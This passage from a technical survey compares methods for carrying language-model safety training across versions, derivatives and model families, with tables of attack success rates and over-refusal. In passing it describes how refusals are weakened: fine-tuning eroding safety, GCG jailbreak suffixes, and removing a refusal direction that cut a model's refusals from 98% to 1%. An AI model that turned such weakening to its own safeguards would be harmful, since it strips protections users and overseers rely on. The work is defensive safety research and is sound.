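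Heirloom transfers personalisation through the old model's answers instead of its weights. The old personalised model answers a set of prompts, and a new adapter is trained to give the same answers. After Qwen3-4B was upgraded to the later release, this method reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 58.3% from retraining on the users' original labels. A developer could adapt it for safety by having the old instruct model answer harmful and harmless prompts and training the new one to match. This takes more compute than adding a weight difference, but it works even when the two models have different designs. For film tagging, the process took 38 minutes on a phone with a 4B model.

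### Do refusals carry over?

Lin, Cao, Chen and their colleagues did not measure refusals, ASR or over-refusal, and neither did either re-basin paper, so their results don't show that safety training survives the transfer. A high IFEval score is particularly weak evidence, because a model that follows harmless instructions well can follow harmful ones equally well. Skills and refusals also don't always change together, as Seth and colleagues' medical fine-tune showed.

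The best direct evidence comes from an older paper, *Chat Vector* (2023), by Huang, Li and colleagues. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on Traditional Chinese text, then added the difference in weights between Meta's Llama 2 chat model and its base. They tested the results on 200 prompts in each of seven categories, using GPT-3.5 to judge whether the answers were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in four of these categories.

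| Model | Insults | Discrimination | Crime | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, trained on Chinese text and instructions | 66.0% | 24.0% | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| The same model + chat difference | 7.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 chat, trained on Chinese text and instructions | 13.0% | 11.5% | 14.5% | 2.5% |

Adding the difference removed most of the unsafe answers in the first three categories. It also worked better than training the chat model on Chinese, probably because that later training weakened the chat model's safety. A developer who has the choice should perhaps update the base model first and add the safety difference last.

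The strength of the difference mattered much more here than in Cao and colleagues' capability tests. For another Chinese model based on Llama 2, halving the difference raised the share of unsafe answers from 2.5% to 47.5% for insults and from 0.5% to 17.0% for crime. At full strength, however, the model answered only 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese and most of the rest in English. When the model had also been instruction-tuned in Chinese, half strength fixed the language problem and kept unsafe answers at 1.5% or less in every category.

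These results make it plausible that a weight difference can carry refusals to another model, but the target was the same base model with extra training, which is an easier case than a new release. The team left out the benchmark's six types of attack. It also did not test harmless requests, so the safer models may simply have refused more requests of every kind. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports better safety scores after swapping safety vectors between the 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models, but each vector was a single direction rather than a full weight difference.

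For Llama 3.0 and 3.1, anyone could fill much of this gap without training a model, since Meta has published the base and instruct models for both versions. They would run the same harmful and harmless prompts on both official instruct models and on the Llama 3.1 base with the old weight difference added. If the combined model matched Llama 3.0 Instruct on both ASR and over-refusal, the old safety training would have carried over. Comparing the combined model with Llama 3.1 Instruct would show what the developer gave up by not repeating the post-training.

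### Old faults come too

A weight difference contains everything that post-training changed, including the mistakes. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.0's post-training lowered its MMLU score from 66.7 to 64.9. Adding the same difference to Llama 3.1 lowered that model's score from 66.8 to 65.1, whereas Meta's new post-training raised it to 72.9. If the old instruct model refuses to explain how to "kill a process", or complies with harmful requests in Turkish, a new model given its weight difference may well do the same.

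Adding a weight difference from someone else's fine-tune could also make a new model less safe. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish instructions and added the resulting difference to Llama 3.1 Instruct, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7 to 43.2. Any safety drift in the Turkish model would be part of that difference, so adding it could weaken the new model's refusals even though nobody had fine-tuned that model. Lin and colleagues did not check for this.

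Heirloom's approach has the same drawback, because the new adapter learns from the old model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Retraining on the original labels corrected more of the old mistakes. A developer who reuses safety training in either way should therefore first test the new model on the old one's known failures, including jailbreaks that worked on it. Mitra's old attacks mostly failed on new generations of Gemma, but they may work better on a model that reuses its predecessor's safety training.

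## Can one safety patch serve many derivatives of the same base?

A full weight difference includes everything that post-training changed, including faults, and takes up as much space as the model. A safety patch should contain only the safe behaviour. The developer extracts the patch once, usually from the instruct model, and stores it in a separate file. The developer can then attach it to any derivative of that model and remove it if problems appear in the derivative. For the family of 72 derivatives in the earlier example, this would replace 72 training runs with 18 extractions.

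The patch has to match the derivative's layer count and matrix sizes, but it usually does, because fine-tuning rarely changes either. The harder requirement is that the patch has roughly the same effect on the derivative as on the original model, even though fine-tuning has changed the derivative's weights.

### SafeGene: an adapter with one setting per layer

*SafeGene* starts with two copies of an instruct model and slightly weakens the refusals of one. It then attaches a LoRA adapter to every layer of the weakened copy, freezes the rest, and trains the adapter until that copy answers harmful prompts as the unmodified one does. The training rewards safe answers and token probabilities close to the unmodified copy's. It also includes harmless prompts, so that the adapter doesn't spoil ordinary answers. This stage uses no medical or legal data, so the adapter should contain little besides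 safety.

Next, the researchers decide which layers to keep. They measure the average size of each layer's activations on harmful prompts (μₕ) and on harmless ones (μ_b), and give the layer the score

c = max(0, μₕ − γμ_b),

where γ sets the penalty for reacting to harmless prompts. With γ = 1, a layer that averages 12 on harmful prompts and 10 on harmless ones scores 2. A layer with averages of 12 and 13 scores 0 and drops out. On Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the best 70% of layers gave a lower ASR than keeping all of them or a random 70%.

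To patch a derivative, the developer multiplies each layer's stored correction by a number α. Each α starts at 1, and the developer tunes only these numbers, using a few safety examples from the derivative's field. A model with 28 layers would need about 20 examples.

The researchers tested this on five instruct models, each fine-tuned separately for four tasks, including sorting news stories by topic. The table gives the average ASR on three sets of harmful prompts, and the smallest and largest reductions across the four tasks.

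| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With SafeGene | Reduction by task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.4% | 17.5 to 26.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.8% | 9.9 to 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% | 5.1 to 14.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% | 4.3 to 14.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% | 2.8 to 7.7 |

The patch reduced Llama-3-8B's ASR only slightly, but that more than reversed the 3.5-point increase from fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the patch brought the ASR far below where it began. That could reflect better judgement or more refusals of every kind, and the experiments did not measure over-refusal.

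Average accuracy on the four tasks hardly changed, going from 90.06% before the patch to 90.12% after it. The second figure includes one odd result, a gain of 5.9 points for GLM-4-9B on news stories. The other 19 models lost an average of 0.25 points. These tasks need only short answers, so they don't show whether a patched medical assistant can still explain a treatment properly.

Tuning the α values made little difference. On one set of harmful prompts, the patch reduced the average attack success rate of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models from 49.6% to about 36% with every α left at 1, and to 34.6% after tuning. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply the same patch to many derivatives without adjusting it for each.

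The two judges' estimates of the attack success rate (ASR) before patching differed more than tenfold, although both found a clear improvement with the patch. Beaver-dam-7B, the main judge, gave the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models an ASR of 42.9% without the patch. Qwen3.5-Flash, which judged a sample of 2,400 answers, classified 80 (3.3%) as successful attacks without the patch and only 11 with it.

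### The Safety Direction Adapter: a rank-one update

The SafeGene researchers made all their own derivatives. Han and Takahashi instead patched models that other people had published, including the Llama and Qwen derivatives described earlier.

To make the patch, they run harmful and harmless prompts through the instruct model and record its activations at the last token before the answer. They subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one and scale the result to length 1, which gives a safety direction, v. In their main design, they do this separately for each layer. For a model of one or two billion parameters, extraction uses about 6,000 prompts and takes one or two minutes on a single older GPU, because the model doesn't have to write any answers.

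For a weight matrix W that writes into the model's activations, the patch is

ΔW = λv(vᵀW).

For an input x, the unpatched matrix W outputs Wx, whose component along v is vᵀWx. The patch adds λ times that component and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Suppose the activations have only two dimensions, v is (1, 0), and W outputs (3, 4). With λ = 0.2, the patched matrix in the instruct model outputs (3.6, 4). On a derivative, the stored patch still uses the instruct model's W, so it adds a fifth of what that W would output along v.

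The update has rank one, because every column of ΔW is a multiple of v. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the developer stores 8,192 numbers, a sixteenth as many as for a rank-16 LoRA adapter. The file uses the same format as other LoRA adapters, so a user can load and unload it with common tools.

The table shows how the main design changed each derivative group's average scores, in percentage points. A negative number under Excess means more refusals of harmless requests. The last column compares the gain in the four-axis average with what the derivatives had lost relative to their instruct model.

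| Derivatives of | Models | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Average | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 | 55% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 | −11% |

The 55% and 36% figures overstate how much the patch recovered. The small Llama derivatives' largest loss was 9.5 points on General, and the patch restored none of it. The patch raised their Safety score above the instruct model's, and in the average this extra safety offsets the missing knowledge. The small Qwen derivatives had lost 20.1 points on Excess, and the patch made them slightly worse. The patch reliably increases refusals of harmful requests, but it also leads to some additional refusals of harmless ones, especially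 in the 27B models.

Results varied more between models than these averages show. The Aegis derivative, which probably never had Meta's refusal training, gained 6.5 points on its four-axis average. Sushi-Coder, which had become much less safe, gained only 0.1. Three of the eight Llama models got worse overall, with code-instruct losing 2.0 points, the Russian Vikhr model 1.8 and CyberXP_Agent 1.1. Vikhr was already safer than the instruct model, so it had little to gain. The patch raised its Safety score by half a point and lowered its Excess score by 4.8.

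Part of the trouble came from the harmless prompts, which Han and Takahashi had taken from tests of over-refusal and general knowledge. Subtracting these prompts' average may have pushed the models away from answering such questions. When they used ordinary instructions from Alpaca instead, Vikhr's overall change went from −1.8 to +0.5. For hh_harmful, a Qwen derivative, it went from +0.2 to +2.8, although the gain in Safety shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. They tried this on only those two models, so the fix is promising but not yet established.

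One score isn't enough to choose a patch. With a different extraction design, which used a single direction for all layers and λ = 1, the Qwen derivatives gained 26.8 points on Cyber but lost 21.8 on Excess. A developer who measured only misuse would have picked that patch as the best.

The gains may also be smaller outside these tests, because the extraction prompts came from the same 15 benchmarks as the scoring prompts. Some of the improvements are doubtful. In one case the judges changed their label from compliance to refusal, although both answers began by confirming that what the user had asked about malware was possible.

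### Policy patching: a prefix for each model

The prefix that Arif and colleagues propose doesn't change the weights, so it is the easiest of the three patches to remove. It is also the smallest. On Llama-2-7B, the prefix cut a toxicity score by 69%, compared with 73% for a rank-16 LoRA adapter with about 200 times as many parameters and 69% for a rank-1 adapter. The prefix slowed the model by 2.5% and the rank-16 adapter slowed it by 24%, though a user can avoid the adapter's delay by merging it into the weights.

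The researchers trained prefixes for models that complied too readily with harmful requests, including Mistral 7B. They kept a training pair only if Llama Guard rated the safer model's answer safe and the original model's answer unsafe. On 320 HarmBench requests, the patched models had attack success rates comparable to those of the safer models they had learned from.

The main experiments train a separate prefix for each model, so none of this shows that one prefix can serve many derivatives. A prefix made for Llama-2-7B would load on any derivative with the same embedding size, but training adjusted it to one set of weights. If every derivative needs its own prefix, the patch saves storage and distribution but not training. The toxicity prefix took 1.7 hours to train, so at that rate 72 derivatives of similar size would need about 122 hours.

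Prefixes are also hard to combine. Llama-2-7B had a toxic rate of 100% on a set of difficult prompts, and the toxicity prefix lowered it to 43%. Arif and colleagues then tried to add a second repair, for gender bias:

| How they combined the repairs | Toxic rate |
|---|---|
| Toxicity prefix alone | 43% |
| Average of two separately trained prefixes | 100% |
| A second prefix trained to follow the first | 83% |
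| One prefix trained on toxicity, then on bias with toxicity examples mixed in | 58% |

Averaging probably fails because the vectors in a prefix work together, and vectors at the same position in two prefixes need not have the same function. A vendor who finds a new fault each month would therefore have to keep retraining one cumulative patch and check each time that it still fixes the older faults.

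### Five other ways to patch a model

RESTA (2024) resembles the weight transfers between versions. A developer trains an instruct model to be unsafe, subtracts the unsafe model's weights from the original's, and adds the resulting safety vector to a derivative. SafetyLock (2024) adds stored offsets to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, change RESTA's recipe in two ways. They train the unsafe copy under a linear approximation, in which the model's output changes in proportion to the change in its weights. Separate weight changes should then add up with less interference. They also scale the safety vector Δ to suit each derivative, multiplying it by

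α = β × ‖Δ_task‖ / ‖Δ‖,

where Δ_task is the weight change from fine-tuning, ‖·‖ is the overall size of a change, and β is normally 0.1. If fine-tuning changed the weights by 20 and the safety vector has size 5, α is 0.4 and the added vector has size 2. The method then shrinks the vector further in layers where it overlaps most with the fine-tune. This takes no training for each derivative, but it does require the pretrained checkpoint, which some developers don't publish.

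*You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) presents NeWTral, which produces a different correction for every adapter. The researchers train LoRA adapters in pairs, one on material from a profession and the other on the same material plus safety data. A neural network then learns to turn the first kind into the second, and each base model needs its own network. A user who downloads a new adapter runs its weights through the network once and gets back a safer adapter, without needing any training data.

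The newest of the five is SPECTRA, which Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. Like the Safety Direction Adapter, it strengthens a direction r taken from the instruct model, but it tries to do so only for harmful prompts. The new weights are

W′ = W + αr(rᵀΠW),

where Π keeps only the part of the output that is most active when the derivative reads harmful prompts. If a harmless prompt produces little output of that kind, the patch should barely affect it. The developer has to run harmful prompts through each derivative to work out Π.

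| Method | What it needs | What it stores | Can a user detach it? | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Instruct model and an unsafe copy of it | A weight difference as large as the model | By subtracting it or restoring the old weights | 13 public derivatives, in two later studies |
| SafetyLock | Instruct model, pairs of safe and unsafe answers | Offsets for the activations | Yes, while the model runs | 8 public Llama derivatives, in a later study |
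| EnchTable | Instruct and pretrained models, harmful questions with answers | A weight difference for selected layers | By subtracting it or restoring the old weights | 5 public derivatives |
| NeWTral | Many pairs of unsafe and safer adapters | One translator per base model | By going back to the original adapter | The researchers' own adapters for 7 models, 14 public adapters |
| SPECTRA | Instruct model's refusal direction, harmful prompts run through each derivative | A rank-one weight change per matrix | By subtracting it or restoring the old weights | 5 public medical, legal and financial derivatives |

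Chhabra and colleagues report that SPECTRA substantially improved refusals, including on harmful questions from the derivatives' own fields, with negligible change in false refusals. The other methods were mostly tested on general harmful requests, which is a limitation for a legal or financial assistant whose worst failures are specific to its work. Tests in those fields are still small. Chhabra and colleagues had no standard ones to use, so they wrote 201 prompts for law and 142 for finance.

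### Why rankings change between studies

Published results for these methods are hard to compare. Seth and colleagues point out that most papers test a repair using the researchers' own weakened model, judge and versions of the rival methods. Their SafeTune library is designed to compare more than thirty methods fairly by running them on the same fine-tuned checkpoints and scoring them with the same judges, settings and seven sets of harmful prompts. It also tests general skills and the skill the model was fine-tuned for. It reports over-refusal separately, so refusing harmless requests can't raise a model's safety score.

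SafeTune's comparison also covers what each kind of repair demands of the user, which may rule a method out before any score matters.

| Kind of repair | What the user must supply | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the weights | The derivative and reference checkpoints | A patched checkpoint, in seconds |
| Safer fine-tuning | The original model and the fine-tuning data | A new checkpoint, after hours of training |
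| Unlearning | The derivative, material to forget and material to keep | A new checkpoint, after training |
| Steering the activations | Any model, plus stored directions or similar data | A wrapper around the model, with no new checkpoint |

Someone who has downloaded a stranger's derivative usually lacks the fine-tuning data, so they can't redo the fine-tuning more safely. They can still use steering methods such as SafetyLock, but Seth and colleagues exclude these from comparisons between repaired checkpoints because steering doesn't produce a new checkpoint.

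Conflicting results for SafeLoRA, which projects a fine-tune onto a supposed safety subspace, show why a shared protocol is needed. In the tests for *SafeGene*, it lowered the ASR of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tunes from 47.5% to 40.6% and barely changed their accuracy. When Wu and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a public model from the same family, the share of unsafe answers rose from 32.4% to 57.5% and the coding score fell from 68.3% to zero. The coding model was trained on more than 500,000 examples, compared with 9,000 for each of the others, so it had probably moved much further from the original. A correction that works on a lightly fine-tuned model may therefore damage a heavily fine-tuned one.

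RESTA was almost as erratic in the same study. The table gives each model's share of unsafe answers and its score on its own task without a patch, with RESTA, and with the version of EnchTable that patches only the attention layers.

| Public model | Unsafe answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Code-LLaMA3-8B | 80.2% → 2.0% / 2.9% | 67.4 → 61.6 / 63.2 |
| MAmmoTH2-8B-Plus (maths) | 47.1% → 4.2% / 0.9% | 59.7 → 44.3 / 57.8 |
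| BioMedical-LLaMA3-8B | 8.3% → 23.3% / 0.3% | 73.7 → 61.7 / 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.4% → 5.6% / 5.4% | 68.3 → 66.2 / 72.6 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 64.8% → 64.5% / 15.0% | 40.6 → 40.6 / 43.6 |

RESTA removed nearly all the unsafe answers from the Llama-based coding model, but almost tripled them in the medical model and had practically no effect on the Mistral model. It also lowered the mathematics model's score by a quarter. EnchTable made all five models safer and lowered scores by at most 4.2 points on any task, the strongest result here on third-party models. However, its strength, β, must be set carefully. On the Llama coding model, unsafe answers stayed below the instruct model's level only when β was between about 0.1 and 0.14, and they became more common again at higher settings. The task scores also don't measure whether the patched models refuse harmless questions.

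Han and Takahashi did measure that when they compared three patches on their eight small Llama derivatives:

| Patch | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

The SafetyLock paper reported that the method cut harmful answers from about 60% to under 1% on toxic fine-tunes its developers had made. On these public models, it mostly made the derivatives refuse more of everything. The comparison isn't entirely fair to SafetyLock, because Han and Takahashi used one fixed strength without looking for a better one. Their own patch also had an advantage, since they extracted it with prompts from the same benchmarks they used for scoring, while the two rivals used data from their own developers. The zero under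 General is also weak evidence, because even the instruct model scored only 16.9 out of 100 on that axis and had little skill to lose.

### Does each derivative need a different correction?

A fixed patch can serve many derivatives only if the same correction works for, say, a medical derivative and a legal one. Arazzi and colleagues checked this by subtracting each unsafe adapter from its safer twin to get a correction for each of eight fields. Corrections for different fields had an average cosine similarity of 0.028, where 0 means unrelated. An unsafe adapter and its safer twin had a similarity of 0.207, so the measure can detect a relationship when there is one. They conclude that no single direction in the weights could repair every adapter.

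This objection is serious, but weaker than it looks from the 0.207 figure. That figure comes from comparing whole adapters rather than corrections, so it doesn't show how similar two corrections for the same field would be. Two training runs can differ a lot by chance, which may explain some of the mismatch between fields. The adapters were also added to pretrained models that had never learned to refuse, so each correction had to supply all of the model's safety. A patch for a derivative of an instruct model often only needs to strengthen refusals that partly remain.

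The corrections varied much more than their effects did. When Arazzi and colleagues repaired an adapter, the model's activations moved 36.7 units along a refusal direction for harmful prompts and only 6.1 for harmless questions. Different changes to the weights can evidently produce much the same shift in activations. If so, a patch that stores a direction in the activations is more likely to work on many derivatives than one that stores a particular change to the weights.

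Chhabra and colleagues found some support for this in a medical derivative of Llama 2. They used GCG, an automated attack that adds text chosen to break a model's refusals, and a simpler form of their patch that omits Π. The attack succeeded 31% of the time on the unpatched model. Strengthening the derivative's own refusal direction reduced that to 25%, while strengthening the instruct model's direction reduced it to 4%. The 4% came from patching the layer where the derivative's refusal direction was strongest. Patching the layer that was best in the instruct model reduced the rate only to 20%. One stored direction may therefore serve many derivatives, but whoever applies it may still have to find the right layer in each one.

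### Patching a stranger's model

NeWTral shows how much harder it is to repair someone else's adapter. On the researchers' own adapters, it cut the average ASR from about 70% to 13% and kept about 88% of the adapters' knowledge. It did nearly as well when they left a whole field, such as chemistry, out of the translator's training. On 14 adapters downloaded from Hugging Face, harmful answers fell only from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve of the adapters improved, one by 47 points, and two got worse by up to 6 points.

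Some of that shortfall arises because the translator handles only rank-32 adapters with matrices of the shapes in its training data, and passes everything else through unchanged. In the two adapters that got worse, a large part of the weights went through untranslated. When the researchers converted a rank-64 adapter to rank 32 before translating it, its harmful answers fell by 20 points. Without that conversion, the translator would have returned the original file, which a user could have mistaken for a repaired one.

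It is safest to assume that a patch tested on ten derivatives may still fail on an eleventh. Han and Takahashi advise companies to test each model with and without the patch before release, and to rely on an untested patch only where little is at stake or while arranging a proper audit. They also warn against using safety notes on model cards to predict which models will benefit. The tests should include harmless requests and the derivative's own task, because patches did most of their damage there.

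If the results are bad, a user can stop loading the Safety Direction Adapter or a policy patch. RESTA and EnchTable change the model's weights, so undoing them requires subtracting the patch or restoring a saved copy of the old weights. On the Russian Vikhr model, for example, the standard patch added almost no safety and caused many more needless refusals, so users would do better to leave it off.

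## Can safety be transferred between model families?

A developer who has made a safety patch for Llama can't load it into Gemma or Qwen. Instead, the developer has to train the new model to behave like the old one, or translate part of the old model's internals into a form that fits the new one. In a few tests, training transferred only part of the old model's safety. Translation takes less compute, but there is very little evidence that it carries refusals from one family to another.

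### Why the weights don't fit

Adding a weight difference from one model to another requires both to have the same layout, and models from different families rarely do. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) uses small models from four families, including Llama-3.2-1B with 16 layers, Gemma-2-2B with 26 and Qwen2.5-1.5B with 28. Twelve of Qwen's layers would have no counterpart in Llama. Each family also has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same position in two vocabularies may hold different words.

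Separately trained models may store similar features in different coordinates, so matching layouts wouldn't be enough either. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models do this, and that the same content also emerges at different depths in different models.

### Safety learned during pretraining

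In safety pretraining, the developer adds safety material to the pretraining text instead of leaving refusals to post-training. Maini and colleagues trained SafeLM-1.7B this way. They scored web documents for risk, rewrote the moderately unsafe ones as safer text with more context, and turned the most unsafe ones into refusal dialogues and educational articles.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeLM with SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining. Both had the same safety post-training, and the researchers then fine-tuned both on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. SafeLM's average attack success rate (ASR) on four sets of harmful requests rose from 0.16% to 0.80%, while SmolLM2's rose from 2.58% to 14.16%.

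However, SafeLM is much less capable than SmolLM2, averaging 27.4% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning against SmolLM2's 48.0%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it scored 26.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Few developers would want to release such a model, and repeating safety pretraining for every new model would be very expensive. Shang and colleagues therefore tried to transfer SafeLM's safety to more capable models.

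### Training a student on its own responses

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to match a teacher model. The teacher is usually larger and more capable, but here it is the small SafeLM base model, and the student is an ordinary base model.

The student first writes a response to a safety prompt. At each position in that response, both models give probabilities for the next token, based on the prompt and on what the student has written so far. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is on-policy distillation, because the student learns from its own text. The training minimizes

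E[ Σₗ D(pₗ ‖ qₗ) ], with D(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where pₗ and qₗ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at position l, v runs over the possible tokens, and E is the average over prompts and responses. To save work, the method compares only the student's 16 likeliest tokens at each position.

Suppose the only possible openings are "Sure" and "Sorry". The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. D is then about 1.36. If training moves the student to 0.2 and 0.8, D falls to about 0.04.

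The teacher has never learned to follow instructions, so the student can't learn this from it. The full loss therefore weights distillation at 0.7 and ordinary training on instruction data, some of which concerns safety, at 0.3. The table shows results for SmolLM2 students, with SafeLM for comparison. ASR is averaged over the four sets of harmful requests and is given before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

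| Model and safety training | ASR before | ASR after | Rise (points) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 | 27.42% |
| SmolLM2, post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2, taught by SafeLM on the student's responses | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 | 48.20% |
| SmolLM2, taught by SafeLM on the teacher's responses | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 | 46.51% |
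| SmolLM2, taught by an ordinary safety-trained model on the student's responses | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 | 48.12% |

On-policy distillation from SafeLM more than halved the damage from later fine-tuning, and the student kept its general skills. Students ended up slightly less safe than with post-training alone when the teacher was an ordinary safety-trained model, or when they trained on responses written by SafeLM instead of their own.

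A student that learns only from a safe teacher's text never sees how to recover from its own bad openings. One example shows such a recovery developing during training. Asked for tools that collect email addresses, the student at step 250 apologised and then described some popular ones, but by step 500 it refused without recommending any. The teacher scores every token, so training can also correct what comes after the apology. The comparison between the two kinds of text is slightly confounded, however, because the version with SafeLM's responses also swapped p and q in the formula.

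### Larger students from another family

The Llama tokenizer splits "ammonium" into "ammon" and "ium", while SafeLM's treats it as one token. If training pairs the two models' tokens by position, every pair after that word covers different text. Shang and colleagues solve this with a method called GOLD, which groups tokens that cover the same stretch of text. If Llama gives "ammon" a probability of 0.5 and then "ium" a probability of 0.9, the whole word has a probability of 0.45. Training can compare that with SafeLM's probability for the single token. The loss for each group is

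w₁ D_JS(matched tokens) + w₂ D_ULD(unmatched tokens).

For matched tokens, which appear in both vocabularies, D_JS compares the two models' probabilities token by token, much as D does. The other tokens can't be compared this way, so D_ULD sorts each model's remaining probabilities from largest to smallest and adds up the differences between the two lists. The weight w₁ is the share of the teacher's vocabulary that also appears in the student's, and w₂ is 1 − w₁.

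| Student | Safety training | ASR before | ASR after | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Post-training only | 0.55% | 18.74% | 51.29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Distillation, tokens paired by position | 1.05% | 23.58% | 49.12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Distillation with GOLD | 1.70% | 11.57% | 51.10% |
| Llama-3-8B | Post-training only | 0.47% | 16.66% | 52.08% |
| Llama-3-8B | Distillation with GOLD | 0.44% | 11.86% | 54.51% |

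A small model from one family can thus make a larger model from another more robust, but the benefit is smaller than within a family. At 8B, most of the benefit comes from one test set, TDC, where the distilled model's ASR after fine-tuning was 10%, compared with 28% for the ordinary model. This accounts for 4.5 of the 4.8 points of difference in average ASR. TDC's scores are all multiples of 2%, so it probably has about 50 prompts, and the 18-point difference would come from nine of them. On JailbreakBench, the distilled 8B model did slightly worse than the ordinary one (18% against 15%).

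The test of the Llama students was also fairly gentle. Mathematics was the least damaging kind of fine-tuning in the SafeTune experiments, and Shang and colleagues did not fine-tune these students on code or general instructions. The accuracy tests included no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they don't measure whether the students refuse too much.

With 10% harmful examples mixed into the mathematics data, the 1.7B student's ASR was 51.0%, against 57.4% for the model with only post-training. At 20% and above, the two were about equal, while SafeLM itself remained much safer. Distillation evidently did not transfer all of SafeLM's robustness.

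SafeLM also improved a Qwen model that accepts images. Fine-tuning on science questions raised the distilled model's ASR from 0% to 8.8%, while the ASR of the model given ordinary safety training rose from 0% to 33.3%. All these refusal results depend on a single teacher, because few safety-pretrained models exist.

Another experiment transferred a lack of knowledge instead of refusals. The teacher came from the Deep Ignorance project, which had removed hazardous biology from the pretraining data, and the student was Zephyr-7B. After mathematics training, the student's accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%, while that of a Zephyr version treated with a standard unlearning method rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. But the distilled student did worse on general tests, averaging 51.4% against 56.9%.

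### Copying a safety direction

A developer who can't afford another training run might try to copy one direction in a model's activations. *Turning the Spell Around* does this with rank-one safety injection. The researchers use 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to extract a safety direction s, in much the same way as for the Safety Direction Adapter. Each matrix W that writes into the activations then becomes

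W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ,

where w̄ is the average of W's rows and α sets the strength. For an input x, the change pushes the output along s by α times w̄ᵀx, which is the average of the numbers that W outputs. The Safety Direction Adapter instead strengthens whatever the matrix already writes along its direction.

A direction has one number for each dimension of the activations, so it can only be transferred between models of the same width. Of the models the researchers considered, only the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 have the same width. The researchers gave each model its own direction and then the other's. The table shows the ASR on HarmBench and on the harder jailbreaks in WildJailbreak.

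| Model | Test | No injection | Own direction | Other model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | 81.2% | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | HarmBench | 18.4% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | WildJailbreak | 83.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% |

The smaller model did better with the larger model's direction than with its own, which is surprising if separately trained models use different coordinates. But the two models belong to one family and may have more in common than models from different developers. The experiment also didn't include a random direction as a control, so it's unclear how much the particular direction mattered. Scores on general tests changed by at most 2.1 points.

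Injecting a direction before fine-tuning probably works better than injecting it afterwards. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 99.8% to 82.7%. Injecting the model's own direction afterwards raised the rate only to 85.5%, while injecting it beforehand kept the rate at 98.6%.

The refusal direction also has to come from a model that refuses harmful requests. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) found that a base model's refusal direction had little effect even in the instruct model trained from it. Removing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. With its own direction added, the instruct model refused every harmless request; with the base model's, it refused only 8%. A direction for telling true statements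 from false ones, by contrast, worked almost equally well in both models.

Measurement noise probably doesn't explain that mismatch. When *Beyond Shallow Alignment* re-estimated refusal directions for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the cosine similarities were mostly above 0.9, although they fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in some layers of the post-trained Qwen models. Du and colleagues also found that transfer worked the other way, from the instruct model to the base. A developer should therefore take the refusal direction from a model that has finished its safety training.

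### Translating directions between models

Models of different widths need a translation. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that a simple formula can convert one model's activations a into another's:

a′ ≈ Ma + b,

where M is a matrix and b is a fixed offset. To find them, a researcher runs the same prompts through both models and fits the formula to the activations. The same matrix turns a direction d into Md. The offset drops out, because a direction is the difference between two points and both shift by b.

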